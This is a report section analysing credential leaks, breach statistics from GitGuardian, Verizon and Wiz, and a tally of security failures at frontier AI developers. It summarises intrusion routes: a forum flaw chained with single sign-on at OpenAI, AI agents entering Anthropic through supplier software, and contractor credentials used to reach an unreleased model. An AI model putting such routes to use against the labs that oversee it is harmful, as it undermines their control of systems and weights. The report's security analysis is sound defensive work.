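GitGuardian examined public commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as a co-author. There were 22 in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Over the whole year, GitGuardian found a leak rate of 3.2% for these commits, against 1.5% for all public commits. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for humans, a change that the annual figure doesn't show.

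The yearly and monthly figures must measure different things, because the yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the highest monthly figure. The yearly figure seems to be credentials divided by commits. Claude Code's commits were 0.4% of the total and contained 0.9% of the leaks, or about 3.3 credentials per 100 commits, which is close to 3.2%. The monthly series may count commits with at least one credential, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference.

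Commit size may account for much of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, but by the end of the year the sizes were similar. GitGuardian links the falling leak rate to the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. The model may have helped, but the rate had already peaked by then, and the tool's users had probably changed as it spread.

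*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a preprint, reports a more favourable result for AI tools in general. It compares pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) from five coding agents and from humans between December 2024 and July 2025. Patterns that looked like credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the humans'. The figure for Claude Code was 3.3%, but that is only eight of 241 pull requests, and its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a human's. The study covered only popular projects and didn't test whether the credentials worked, so it can't show whether GitGuardian's August peak reflected the tool, its users or the size of their commits.

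### How accurate are the scanners?

Based on internal evaluations, GitGuardian claims that its false-alarm filter has a precision of about 99% or more. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real credentials, and recall is the share of real credentials that the scanner finds.

Independent tests have produced much worse results. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories in which researchers had labelled 15,084 real credentials by hand. They counted a credential as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the right repository. GitGuardian's scanner found 46% of the credentials, with a precision (the share of its reports that were real credentials) of 19%. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the credentials. Gitleaks, a free tool, found 88% with a precision of 46%.

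These results don't show that four-fifths of GitGuardian's 28.65 million are false. The researchers used an older version of the scanner and counted an alert as false if the string wasn't on their handmade list, which may miss real credentials. False alerts make a scanner's count too high, while missed credentials make it too low. If a scanner raises 100 alerts with 80% precision and 50% recall, 80 of the alerts are real, but 160 credentials exist.

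More recent tests suggest that scanners still raise false alarms and miss credentials. *Argus* (2025) reports 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular repositories. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), TruffleHog found 60% of 400 planted credentials and Gitleaks found 80% to 90%. TruffleHog always reported an AWS key ID when the matching secret key was nearby, but never when the ID appeared alone. Its overall detection rate rose to 83% in files arranged more realistically.

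Academic research has also found widespread leaks, independently of GitGuardian's count. Meli and colleagues monitored new files on GitHub for nearly six months in 2017 and 2018 and searched a snapshot of older projects. They looked only for private keys and API keys with distinctive formats, and found 201,642 different keys in more than 100,000 repositories. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 89% were sensitive. They didn't test whether any worked, because even a harmless test might have caused trouble for the owner.

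*Pushed by Accident* (Krause et al., 2023) surveyed 109 developers and found that 30.3% had encountered a leaked credential at some point in their careers. A developer who encounters a leak may not have caused it.

Valid credentials on public web pages are far rarer. Demir and colleagues found them on 5,693 of 9.3 million domains, or about one in 1,600. They tested keys for only 14 services and looked only at landing pages, so the true figure must be higher.

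### How long leaked credentials keep working

The 64% figure applies only to credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022. One of GitGuardian's headings refers to "secrets leaked in 2022", which is too broad because it would include strings that never worked or that nobody could test.

A year earlier, nearly 70% of the same group had still worked, so owners cancelled less than a tenth of the remaining credentials during 2025. At that pace, it would take nearly eight more years for half of those still working in January 2026 to stop working. Owners cancel credentials much faster at first. Of those that GitGuardian found valid in 2025, 23% had stopped working by the retest, compared with 30% of the 2024 group and 34% of the 2023 group. A credential that isn't cancelled within the first year or so is likely to keep working for a long time.

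Leaked credentials accumulate when companies are slow to cancel them. A company that leaks two working credentials a year and takes four years on average to cancel each one will have about eight exposed at any time. Counting only the new leaks in a year therefore understates how many credentials an intruder could use.

Independent studies also find long delays, although they often measure how long a credential stays visible, not how long it works. Meli and colleagues found that 81% of the keys they monitored were still on GitHub after 16 days. The working keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites had been visible for 12 months on average. That average comes from a snapshot of keys online in September 2025, so it gives too much weight to long exposures, since a key that stays up for a year is more likely to be included than one that stays up for a week. But it also leaves out any time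 the keys stayed online afterwards.

Telling the owners helps, but many remove exposed keys from view without deactivating them. Within two weeks of the first warnings from Demir and colleagues, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, but the number that worked had fallen by only 26%. After nearly six months, 56% still worked. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, reported 160 leaks from open cloud storage, and the owners fixed 95. Some owners closed the storage but left the credentials active, so anyone who had already copied them could keep using them.

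Owners may hesitate to cancel an exposed key because several programs may use it, and cancelling it breaks every one that hasn't received a replacement. Some owners told Demir and colleagues that their keys were safe to publish, but several didn't know that the keys had wider permissions than they intended. One developer had deliberately scrambled keys so that scanners wouldn't notice them. Very large companies can also leave keys exposed for a long time. El Yadmani and colleagues cite database keys at Toyota that stayed in a public repository for almost five years and gave access to personal information about 296,019 customers.

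Leaked credentials stop working sooner when the issuer can cancel them without waiting for the owner. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian emailed 600 organisations about leaked private keys for their website certificates, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and all the certificates were revoked. A company issues many of its own internal credentials, so it can make them expire after a few hours or days, whether or not anyone notices a leak.

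## How do breaches begin, and how often is the cause a mistake?

Intruders most often get in through software flaws. In Verizon's 2026 data, 31% of intrusions began with a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with credential abuse. Mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person caused 8% of breaches, down from 25% two years earlier. Much of that drop comes from changes in which cases Verizon collects. The 8% also excludes many of the security faults that help intruders.

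### Where the cases come from

Verizon's 2026 report covers 22,625 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including law enforcement agencies, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry information-sharing groups. Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents from the public record.

These cases aren't a random sample, and Verizon makes "no claim" that its findings represent all breaches. Its margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only chance variation. Contributors also join and leave, and for this edition Verizon collected much more data in bulk from ransomware gangs and from large extortion and espionage campaigns. The total number of breaches is now more than double the 10,626 in Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024).

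A few hacking campaigns can change the percentage of breaches due to each cause, even if most companies lose data in the same ways as before, because a single campaign can add many breaches with the same cause. In 2025, for example, a criminal gang broke into more than 100 organisations through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software.

The victims in the sample are also mostly small organisations. Of the third of breaches where Verizon knows the victim's size, 94% hit organisations with 1,000 employees or fewer.

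### The first step

Verizon's ranking of first steps, or initial access vectors, excludes breaches that came from a staff mistake or from an insider's misuse of access. About 20,000 breaches remain, and they began as follows:

- **Exploited vulnerability (31%).** The intruder used a flaw in software. The figure was 20% a year earlier.
- **Phishing (16%).** The share was the same a year earlier.
- **Credential abuse (13%).** The intruder logged in with someone else's credential.
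- **Pretexting (6%).** The intruder deceived someone in a live exchange, often by phone, with an invented story.

The remaining third began in some other way or left too little evidence to classify. Verizon's website gives the first figure as 31% "of breaches", but the share is about 27% when all breaches, including mistakes and misuse, are counted.

The data ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the recent growth in AI tools that find software flaws. Verizon advises companies to prepare for a large number of patches because of these tools. They help both attackers and defenders, so it is hard to say whether they will raise or lower the 31% figure.

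### Why credential abuse can be 13%, 39% or 46%

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Intrusions that began with credential abuse | Verizon |
| 16% | The same, without a separate category for pretexting | Verizon |
| 39% | Intrusions with credential abuse at any stage | Verizon |
| 46% | Credential abuse in publicly known incidents from 2024 | Cyentia Institute |

The 13% and 16% figures differ because Verizon changed how it labels some breaches. If a caller pretends to be an employee who has forgotten a password, gets the help desk to reset it, and logs in, Verizon now records pretexting as the first step. Earlier editions could have counted the same breach as credential abuse. Under the earlier labelling, credential abuse fell from 22% to 16% in one year, rather than to the headline figure of 13%.

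The 39% figure for credential abuse includes later stages of the attack. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes it as credential abuse "in the attack chain", though the Center isn't an independent check, because it contributes data to Verizon and publishes the security guidelines that Verizon recommends. An intruder who enters through a software vulnerability often collects passwords from the first machine and uses them to reach others. Vulnerabilities are the first step in 31% of intrusions and appear somewhere in 32% of breaches, so intruders use them almost entirely to get in.

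Once inside, an intruder usually wants an administrator's powers. According to the Center for Internet Security, 83% of the incidents in which intruders gained higher privileges involved no software vulnerability. The figure comes from Verizon, which also says that 9% of incidents did involve one, so the share without one would be 91%. By either figure, most intruders relied on stolen passwords, loose settings or excessive permissions. Verizon also reports on maps of who can control what inside companies' networks. In 16% of the organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least about an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or system. The routes to these takeovers were calculated, not observed in real attacks.

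The Cyentia Institute's 46% is based on a different sample and different categories. It presumably covers only incidents whose public record describes the intruder's method, whereas Verizon's total includes breaches with an unclear first step, which lowers its percentages. This can't explain the whole gap, because credential abuse would rise only to 20% (13 ÷ 66) even if Verizon dropped every breach outside its four named categories.

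The choice of sample probably matters more. Within Verizon's data, credential abuse was the first step in 5% of breaches in Latin America, 6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 20% in North America and 25% in Asia and the Pacific. Criminals' habits are unlikely to differ that much between regions, but the contributors in each region see different kinds of cases.

The range of 13% to 20% is more suitable than 39% for estimating how often a leaked credential lets an intruder in. The 39% figure is useful for judging how many intrusions better control of credentials might interrupt, though some of those intruders would find another way in.

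### What third-party involvement means

Third parties had a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This sounds as if half of all breaches began with a hacked supplier, but Verizon's definition is much broader. It covers three situations:

- The victim's own systems ran a supplier's software, and the software had a vulnerability or a hidden back door.
- The supplier held the victim's data, and an intruder broke into the supplier or into the victim's account there.
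- An intruder broke into the supplier and used its connection or credentials to reach the victim.

Most breaches through a vulnerability belong in the first group. A breach at a company that neglected to patch its firewall can therefore count toward the third-party figure, even if the firewall's maker released the patch months earlier. Since vulnerabilities were the first step in about 27% of all breaches, they could account for more than half of the 48%.

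The other two situations are closer to what people usually mean by a supplier breach, and one attack can combine them. In 2025, attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales software Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data from Salesforce without needing to enter the customers' own networks. A frontier developer that rents computing power or gives contractors access is exposed in the same way.

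### Mistakes have a smaller share, but of a larger total

Verizon puts most accidental breaches in a category called "miscellaneous errors". The share has fallen steeply over three editions:

| Edition | All breaches | Share from errors | Number from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25% | about 2,660 |
| 2026 | 22,625 | 8% | 1,750 |

In the 2025 edition, mistakes caused 12% of breaches. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of breaches caused by mistakes fell by about two thirds, and the number fell by about a third. If the number had stayed at 2,660, the share would still have fallen to 12% because the total number of breaches grew. Most of that growth came from "system intrusion", which includes most ransomware and rose from 36% to 61% of breaches.

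Neither the share nor the number of breaches caused by errors is a rate, because the share depends on how many breaches have other causes and the number depends on who sends Verizon their cases. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many organisations those contributors would have heard from if something had gone wrong. Verizon writes that errors caused breaches "slightly more often than last year", presumably meaning that the number of such breaches rose, because their share fell from 12% to 8%.

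Public administration made up more than 40% of all the error breaches in the report. Errors account for 31% of its 2,410 breaches, or about 750. Of these errors, 88% were misdeliveries, in which someone sent information to the wrong person. Public bodies send many letters and face stricter disclosure rules than private firms. Verizon warns that few contributors supply its government data, so the fall in errors since 2024 could reflect a change in a handful of contributors.

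Across all sectors, misdelivery makes up 61% of errors, misconfiguration 13% and loss of a device or document 11%. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" narrowly here, to mean putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Misconfiguration's 13% share of the 1,750 errors is about 230 cases, or 1% of all breaches.

That 1% is a poor guide to how often companies leave files open. Of the 1,757 incidents in the errors category, 1,750 were confirmed breaches, so the data includes almost no cases where files were exposed but outsiders may never have accessed them. Security researchers find most misconfigured data stores, and Verizon says it doesn't know how often someone malicious found them first. Error breaches involved personal data in 98% of cases and internal documents in only 16%. Disclosure laws, which rarely cover technical files, probably explain much of this difference.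 If a developer left model weights in open storage for a week, Verizon would probably never receive a report of it.

The number of confirmed breaches depends heavily on the available evidence. For lost and stolen devices, the share of incidents confirmed as breaches fell from 82% in the 2025 edition of Verizon's report to 17% in the 2026 edition. Verizon suggests that victims often couldn't confirm whether anyone had opened the files.

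Scans of the internet give a better idea of how much is exposed. GitGuardian searched unprotected GitLab servers, which companies can run themselves to store and manage code, and unprotected Docker registries, which store packaged programs. It found 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 were valid. Each valid credential was exposed through two mistakes, storing it in the code or package and leaving the server open. Because these figures count credentials, they don't show what share of companies had an open server, and they can't be added to Verizon's count of breaches.

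### Errors outside the 8%

How often a mistake is to blame depends on what counts as a mistake. Verizon finds an unintentional "human element" in 62% of breaches, but this includes people who fell for a trick. Many security specialists would hesitate to call that the victim's mistake, because a well-prepared caller can deceive a careful employee.

The gap between 8% and 62% includes many breaches in which an intruder exploited a fault that the company could have fixed. Verizon traces many of 2025's well-known cloud breaches to missing multifactor authentication (MFA, a second proof of identity on top of a password), credentials that nobody had replaced, and accounts with more permissions than they needed. A break-in of this kind would normally count as an intrusion, even though a setting made it possible. Verizon gives no total for these cases, so the share of breaches in which a misconfiguration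 helped is unknown, but it must be well above 1%.

### How long known faults stay open

Companies often leave faults open for months after detection. Verizon measured this by plotting the share of faults still open against the time since they were detected. This method includes unrepaired faults, which an average repair time would leave out, making companies seem to repair faults faster than they do.

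| Fault | Time until half were fixed | Share that stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use | One to four weeks | 9% |
| Missing or faulty MFA on third parties' cloud accounts | About a month | 32% |
| Weak passwords and excessive permissions at third parties | Almost eight months | Close to half |

The data on third parties comes from a company that helps customers monitor their suppliers. Those suppliers may fix faults faster than others do because their customers are monitoring them.

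Only 23% of third parties fixed all their MFA faults, compared with 31% for password and permission faults, even though MFA faults were fixed much faster. This is probably because an organisation with many accounts is excluded from the 23% if it misses even one. That is a sensible standard for security, since an intruder needs only one faulty account.

Excessive permissions take longer to fix because only someone who knows what a program does can decide whether it needs each permission, and removing the wrong one can break the program. By contrast, it is obvious that an administrator's account should have MFA.

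Publicity about attacks seems to encourage organisations to use MFA. In a separate snapshot, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without MFA on their cloud infrastructure. The figure was 14% on Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had been targeted in a well-known campaign.

The table understates how hard software vulnerabilities are to fix because it counts each affected machine separately. Verizon also measured how often organisations fixed a vulnerability on every machine that had it. They did so for only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a listed vulnerability on every machine rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11.

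Faster patching has limits. Each year, 60% to 70% of the affected machines were still unpatched a week after detection, which Verizon thinks may be close to the best organisations can manage. According to its review of 2025, attackers used 29% of the listed vulnerabilities before anyone had disclosed them, so a company that patched everything on the day of release would still have been open to those attacks.

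### Insiders who act on purpose

Insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, and most of them had made a mistake. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3% of the total. The motive was convenience in 60% of misuse cases. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. The motive was money in 33% of cases, espionage in 4%, and a grudge in 4%.

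Convenience can be a more serious risk than it sounds. If a researcher copied model weights to a less secure machine to save time, a thief could use that copy just as well as one made by a spy.

Staff also upload company material to AI services without permission. In a set of 858,440 alerts from software that detects such uploads, source code was the most common type of data, and 3.2% of the alerts involved research or technical documents. These alerts are policy violations and don't show that anyone outside the AI service saw the material.

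Managers who take data usually do it to benefit themselves at a future employer. When someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or is dismissed, Verizon recommends reviewing their recent activity, and says this simple check has caught many breaches. But the check happens after the data has been copied, so for model weights it would identify the thief without recovering the file.

Some insiders lie about who they are to get hired. Verizon estimates that North Korean IT workers used about 15,000 possibly stolen identities to get remote jobs. At three to five identities per worker, that implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Other researchers have found them applying for AI jobs. Most appear to want the salary. Verizon couldn't confirm claims that they also give state hackers access.

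### Espionage and the Information sector

Espionage was a motive in 13% of breaches overall, but the figure varies so much between groups that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. It was 3% in North America, 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. It was 71% among utilities.

Some of these differences must come from how the data was collected. Verizon attributes part of the high figure for Asia to its contributors there, and the bulk collection of data on espionage campaigns may explain the figure for utilities. The North American figure is probably low because the sample contains so many ransomware cases, so 3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of an American AI company's intruders who would be spies.

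About a quarter of espionage incidents involved deceiving people, often over a long period. Some attackers pose as recruiters and ask a programmer to fix a code project that contains hidden malware. The programmer may do this on a personal computer that also holds company passwords.

Verizon counted 1,099 confirmed breaches in the Information sector. Outsiders were involved in 89% of them and insiders in 11%. Money was a motive in 84% and espionage in 16%. Intruders took internal documents in 52% of breaches, personal data in 39% and credentials in 24%. The third most common category was "everything else", which Verizon uses for cases with too little detail to classify.

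A frontier developer may not belong in the Information sector. If it mainly does research, it could equally count as a professional and scientific firm, and espionage was a motive in only 5% of those firms' breaches. Verizon also doesn't break down the Information sector's breaches by how they began. The closest figures for an American developer are for North America, where 30% of breaches began with a vulnerability, 20% with credential abuse and 12% with phishing. Most of the North American victims of known size were probably small businesses, as in the report as a whole.

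## How often have AI companies leaked credentials and internal material?

The *Exposure Report*, released by the cloud security company Wiz in November 2025, found that 65% of the leading private AI companies it checked had accidentally published secret credentials on GitHub. Failures serious enough to make the news are less frequent. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had at least seven such failures, in which outsiders could reach internal material or restricted systems. Averaged across six frontier developers, that is about 0.32 per developer per year, or a 27% chance that a given developer has at least one in a year. With so few cases, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%.

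### What Wiz searched

Wiz examined companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that excludes publicly traded ones such as Google and Meta. The list includes Anthropic, but most of the fifty don't train frontier models. Glean, for example, sells workplace search, and Crusoe builds data centres.

GitHub and commercial scanners already check companies' main repositories, so Wiz searched places these scanners tend to miss. These included each project's full history, the logs of automated builds, and gists, which are code snippets that people share outside a project. Wiz also searched forks, which are copies of a project under another account. It included deleted forks because their code can stay readable.

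Wiz also searched employees' own public repositories and gists. To identify employees, it started with the publicly listed members of each company's GitHub organisation. It then looked for others among the organisation's followers, contributors to its code, accounts with the company's name in the username, and matching accounts on npm and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wiz confirmed these candidates with manual and automated checks, but some of the people it counted may have been outside contributors.

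Wiz reports only "verified" secrets but doesn't define the word. It probably means valid, because Wiz's examples describe what the keys could access, and the first study in the series, *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, refers to "valid secrets".

The examples vary a good deal in seriousness:

- LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, published several keys to its own monitoring service. Some had permission to manage the company's account, and they could also list its members.
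- ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, left one of its own keys in an MCP configuration file.
- A company that Wiz doesn't name left a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service that tracks training runs, also exposed the training data of many private models.

The last case shows that a leaked credential can give direct access to a company's models. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else used the token or how valuable the models were.

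Even a company with no public repositories and 14 members had a leak, while another with 60 repositories and 28 members had none. Wiz started from the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets", but it acknowledges that it didn't find any at some companies.

Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. Some of the credentials may therefore have kept working long after Wiz found them.

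### 65% of which companies?

Wiz's 65% figure for verified secrets leaks is a share of the companies on GitHub, because Wiz scanned its list of 50 "minus the few without a GitHub presence". Wiz's summary and press coverage such as Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* give the denominator as 50, but 65% of 50 is 32.5, which isn't a whole number of companies.

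Wiz doesn't say how many companies it left out. If it left out seven or fewer, only four combinations round to 65%: 32 of 49, 31 of 48, 30 of 46, and 28 of 43. Those counts would be between 56% and 64% of all fifty companies. The correction is small, and a company without a GitHub account may still leak credentials elsewhere.

### Turning 65% into a yearly rate

The 65% is a prevalence, because Wiz searched years of history and counted each company once. Rearranging the formula that links a rate to a probability gives

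λ = −ln(1 − 0.65) ÷ t = 1.05 ÷ t

where t is the number of years over which the leaks accumulated. Wiz doesn't date the leaks, so t has to be an assumption:

| Years of accumulation | First leaks per company per year | Chance of a first leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10% |

Three years is a reasonable central assumption for young companies, but some employees' accounts must go back further.

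If "verified" means that the credential still worked, Wiz would have missed every credential that leaked and stopped working before the search, so the share of companies that have ever leaked one must be higher than 65%. For companies older than most of their leaked keys, the important figure is then how long a leaked key keeps working. If λ working keys leak each year and stay valid for D years on average, the chance of having at least one working key exposed is 1 − exp(−λD). The table still applies with D in place of t, but the rate now covers all leaks of working keys, not just the first. When GitGuardian retested keys confirmed in 2022, most still worked more than three years later, which suggests that D could well be three years or more.

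The number of companies also limits the precision of the estimate. If Wiz found leaks at 30 of 46 companies, the 95% interval for the share of similar companies with leaks is 51% to 77%. With t set to three years, that gives 0.24 to 0.49 first leaks per company per year. The choice of t affects this rate more than the sampling error does.

These rates count a key to a trial account the same as the token that gave access to 1,000 models, so they don't measure the chance of a serious loss. Wiz doesn't say how many of the leaks were serious, or whether Anthropic was among the companies with a leak.

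### Seven public failures

A count of known failures at frontier developers bears more directly on model weights, but without a fixed rule for what to include, the total would depend on which stories are memorable. The table below covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2026. It includes an event if outsiders could reach the developer's credentials, source code, unpublished documents or restricted systems, whether the fault was the developer's or a supplier's. The developer must also have acknowledged the event, or a news organisation must have reported it.

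The rule excludes leaks of model weights, thefts by employees, break-ins by developers' own AI agents, and failures that affected only customers' data. In March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT showed some subscribers other people's names, email addresses and partial card details, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. The rule also excludes the case of the ChatGPT app for Mac, which stored conversations unencrypted on the user's computer until OpenAI fixed it in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

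| Date and developer | Cause | What was exposed | Did outsiders take it? | Who found it | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, OpenAI | Intrusion by an unknown method | Staff discussions of AI designs | Yes | Not known | 15 months after OpenAI told staff |
| February 2025, Anthropic | Release mistake | Source code of an early Claude Code | Not known | Not known | Not known |
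| March 2026, Anthropic | Files public by default | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Yes, at least some | Outside researchers | Same day that Anthropic heard |
| March 2026, Anthropic | Release mistake | About 500,000 lines of Claude Code | Yes, widely | Outside researcher | About a day after release |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Contractor's credentials and data from a supplier's breach | Use of an unreleased model | Yes, reportedly | A source told Bloomberg | Within three weeks |
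| July 2026, OpenAI | Flaws in a forum and a login system | Staff ChatGPT accounts and internal code | Only researchers, as far as is known | Hacktron AI | About two months |
| By October 2026, Anthropic | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Sales, personnel and IT data, and Slack messages | Only researchers, as far as is known | Cathedral | About three weeks after Anthropic heard |

The table gives a minimum count. It omits the reported open database at DeepSeek and the reported leak of xAI keys, both of which still need checking against first-hand accounts, and it doesn't cover suppliers' breaches in general. The lack of a row for Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek is not evidence that the company has had no leaks.

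### Files that Anthropic published by accident

Three of the seven failures involved no break-in. In the first case from March 2026, Anthropic kept the images, documents and drafts for its website in a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Staff evidently forgot to mark some files private, and anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in.

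Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune, found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. Many were discarded banners and logos, so the file count overstates how serious the leak was. But the files also included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic blamed human error in the system's configuration and said the files were unrelated to its core infrastructure or security architecture.

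According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents after the magazine alerted it. By then others had copies. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* infers the likely cause partly from an archived copy of the draft. How long the files had been open before anyone noticed is unknown.

Five days after that story, a researcher named Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code on npm. Software companies usually scramble such code before they release it, and a source map is a file that translates it back into the original. Anthropic included one in version 2.1.88 by mistake, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Shou posted his discovery on X, and the complete code was in several public repositories within hours, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic removed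 the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", using "breach" to mean a break-in. It was a breach by Verizon's broader definition, because the code is known to have reached people whom Anthropic hadn't authorised to see it. Anthropic also said the leak included no credentials or sensitive customer data.

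Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, that the leak probably happened because someone took a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If the company is right, the file got through even though the checks ran as intended, which is not much more reassuring than someone bypassing them.

It was also the second such leak. In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code, including how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic took that version down. The repeat suggests that one failure at a company is a sign that more may follow, at least until the company fixes the process behind the first.

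### Ways in through suppliers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. A small group from a private online forum was using the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

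The group seems to have needed both credentials and stolen information to get in. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was running from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies people to train AI models.

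Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased models. The group had access to a model but not to its weights, so Anthropic can end that access. The case shows that a developer's restrictions depend on the security of every supplier that holds a key or knows the naming scheme.

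Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including cloud credentials, API keys and internal messages. The amount is uncertain because criminals auctioning data have good reason to exaggerate. The Mercor theft and the Mythos case share a row because the Mythos case is the main evidence that the theft exposed anything about a frontier developer.

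The second route through suppliers was ordinary office software. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI tools for cyber attack and defence, entered Anthropic's systems under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, says Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to the products Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and Cathedral's AI agents found a way in in less than 12 hours.

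The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, and some contact details for customers and partners. Anthropic said they didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It shut down the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the flaws were fixed, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

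The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both have something to gain. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that an alarming report is good advertising for Cathedral, and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

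Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, but both came after the agents had reached the data.

### OpenAI's two intrusions

The oldest case in the table took the longest to become public. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

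They had two reasons, according to people familiar with the incident. The hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Neither reason has much to do with how valuable the technical details were. OpenAI later said the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The hacker still obtained details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

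In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. They started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that they combined the forum's flaw with a weakness in single sign-on, the system that lets a person use one login for many services. This gave them access to several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then to the internal systems.

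OpenAI says that this repository doesn't contain model weights or the critical details of its models, and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with stricter controls. Hacktron's attack took less than 72 hours and, Infobae reports, under $3,000 of AI use. Ordinary criminals, as well as states, could afford an attack like this. OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward.

### The crude rate

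OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each contribute four developer-years, with 2026 counted as a full year. xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, are counted from 2024 and contribute three each. Seven failures over the total of 22 developer-years is a rate of 0.32 per developer-year (7 ÷ 22).

The intervals below assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The first interval runs from 0.13, the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seven or more failures, to 0.66, the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer.

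| Failures counted | Number | Developer-years | Rate | 95% interval | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.66 | 27% |
| Accidental publication | 3 | 22 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 13% |
| Access by uninvited outsiders | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.33 | 9% |
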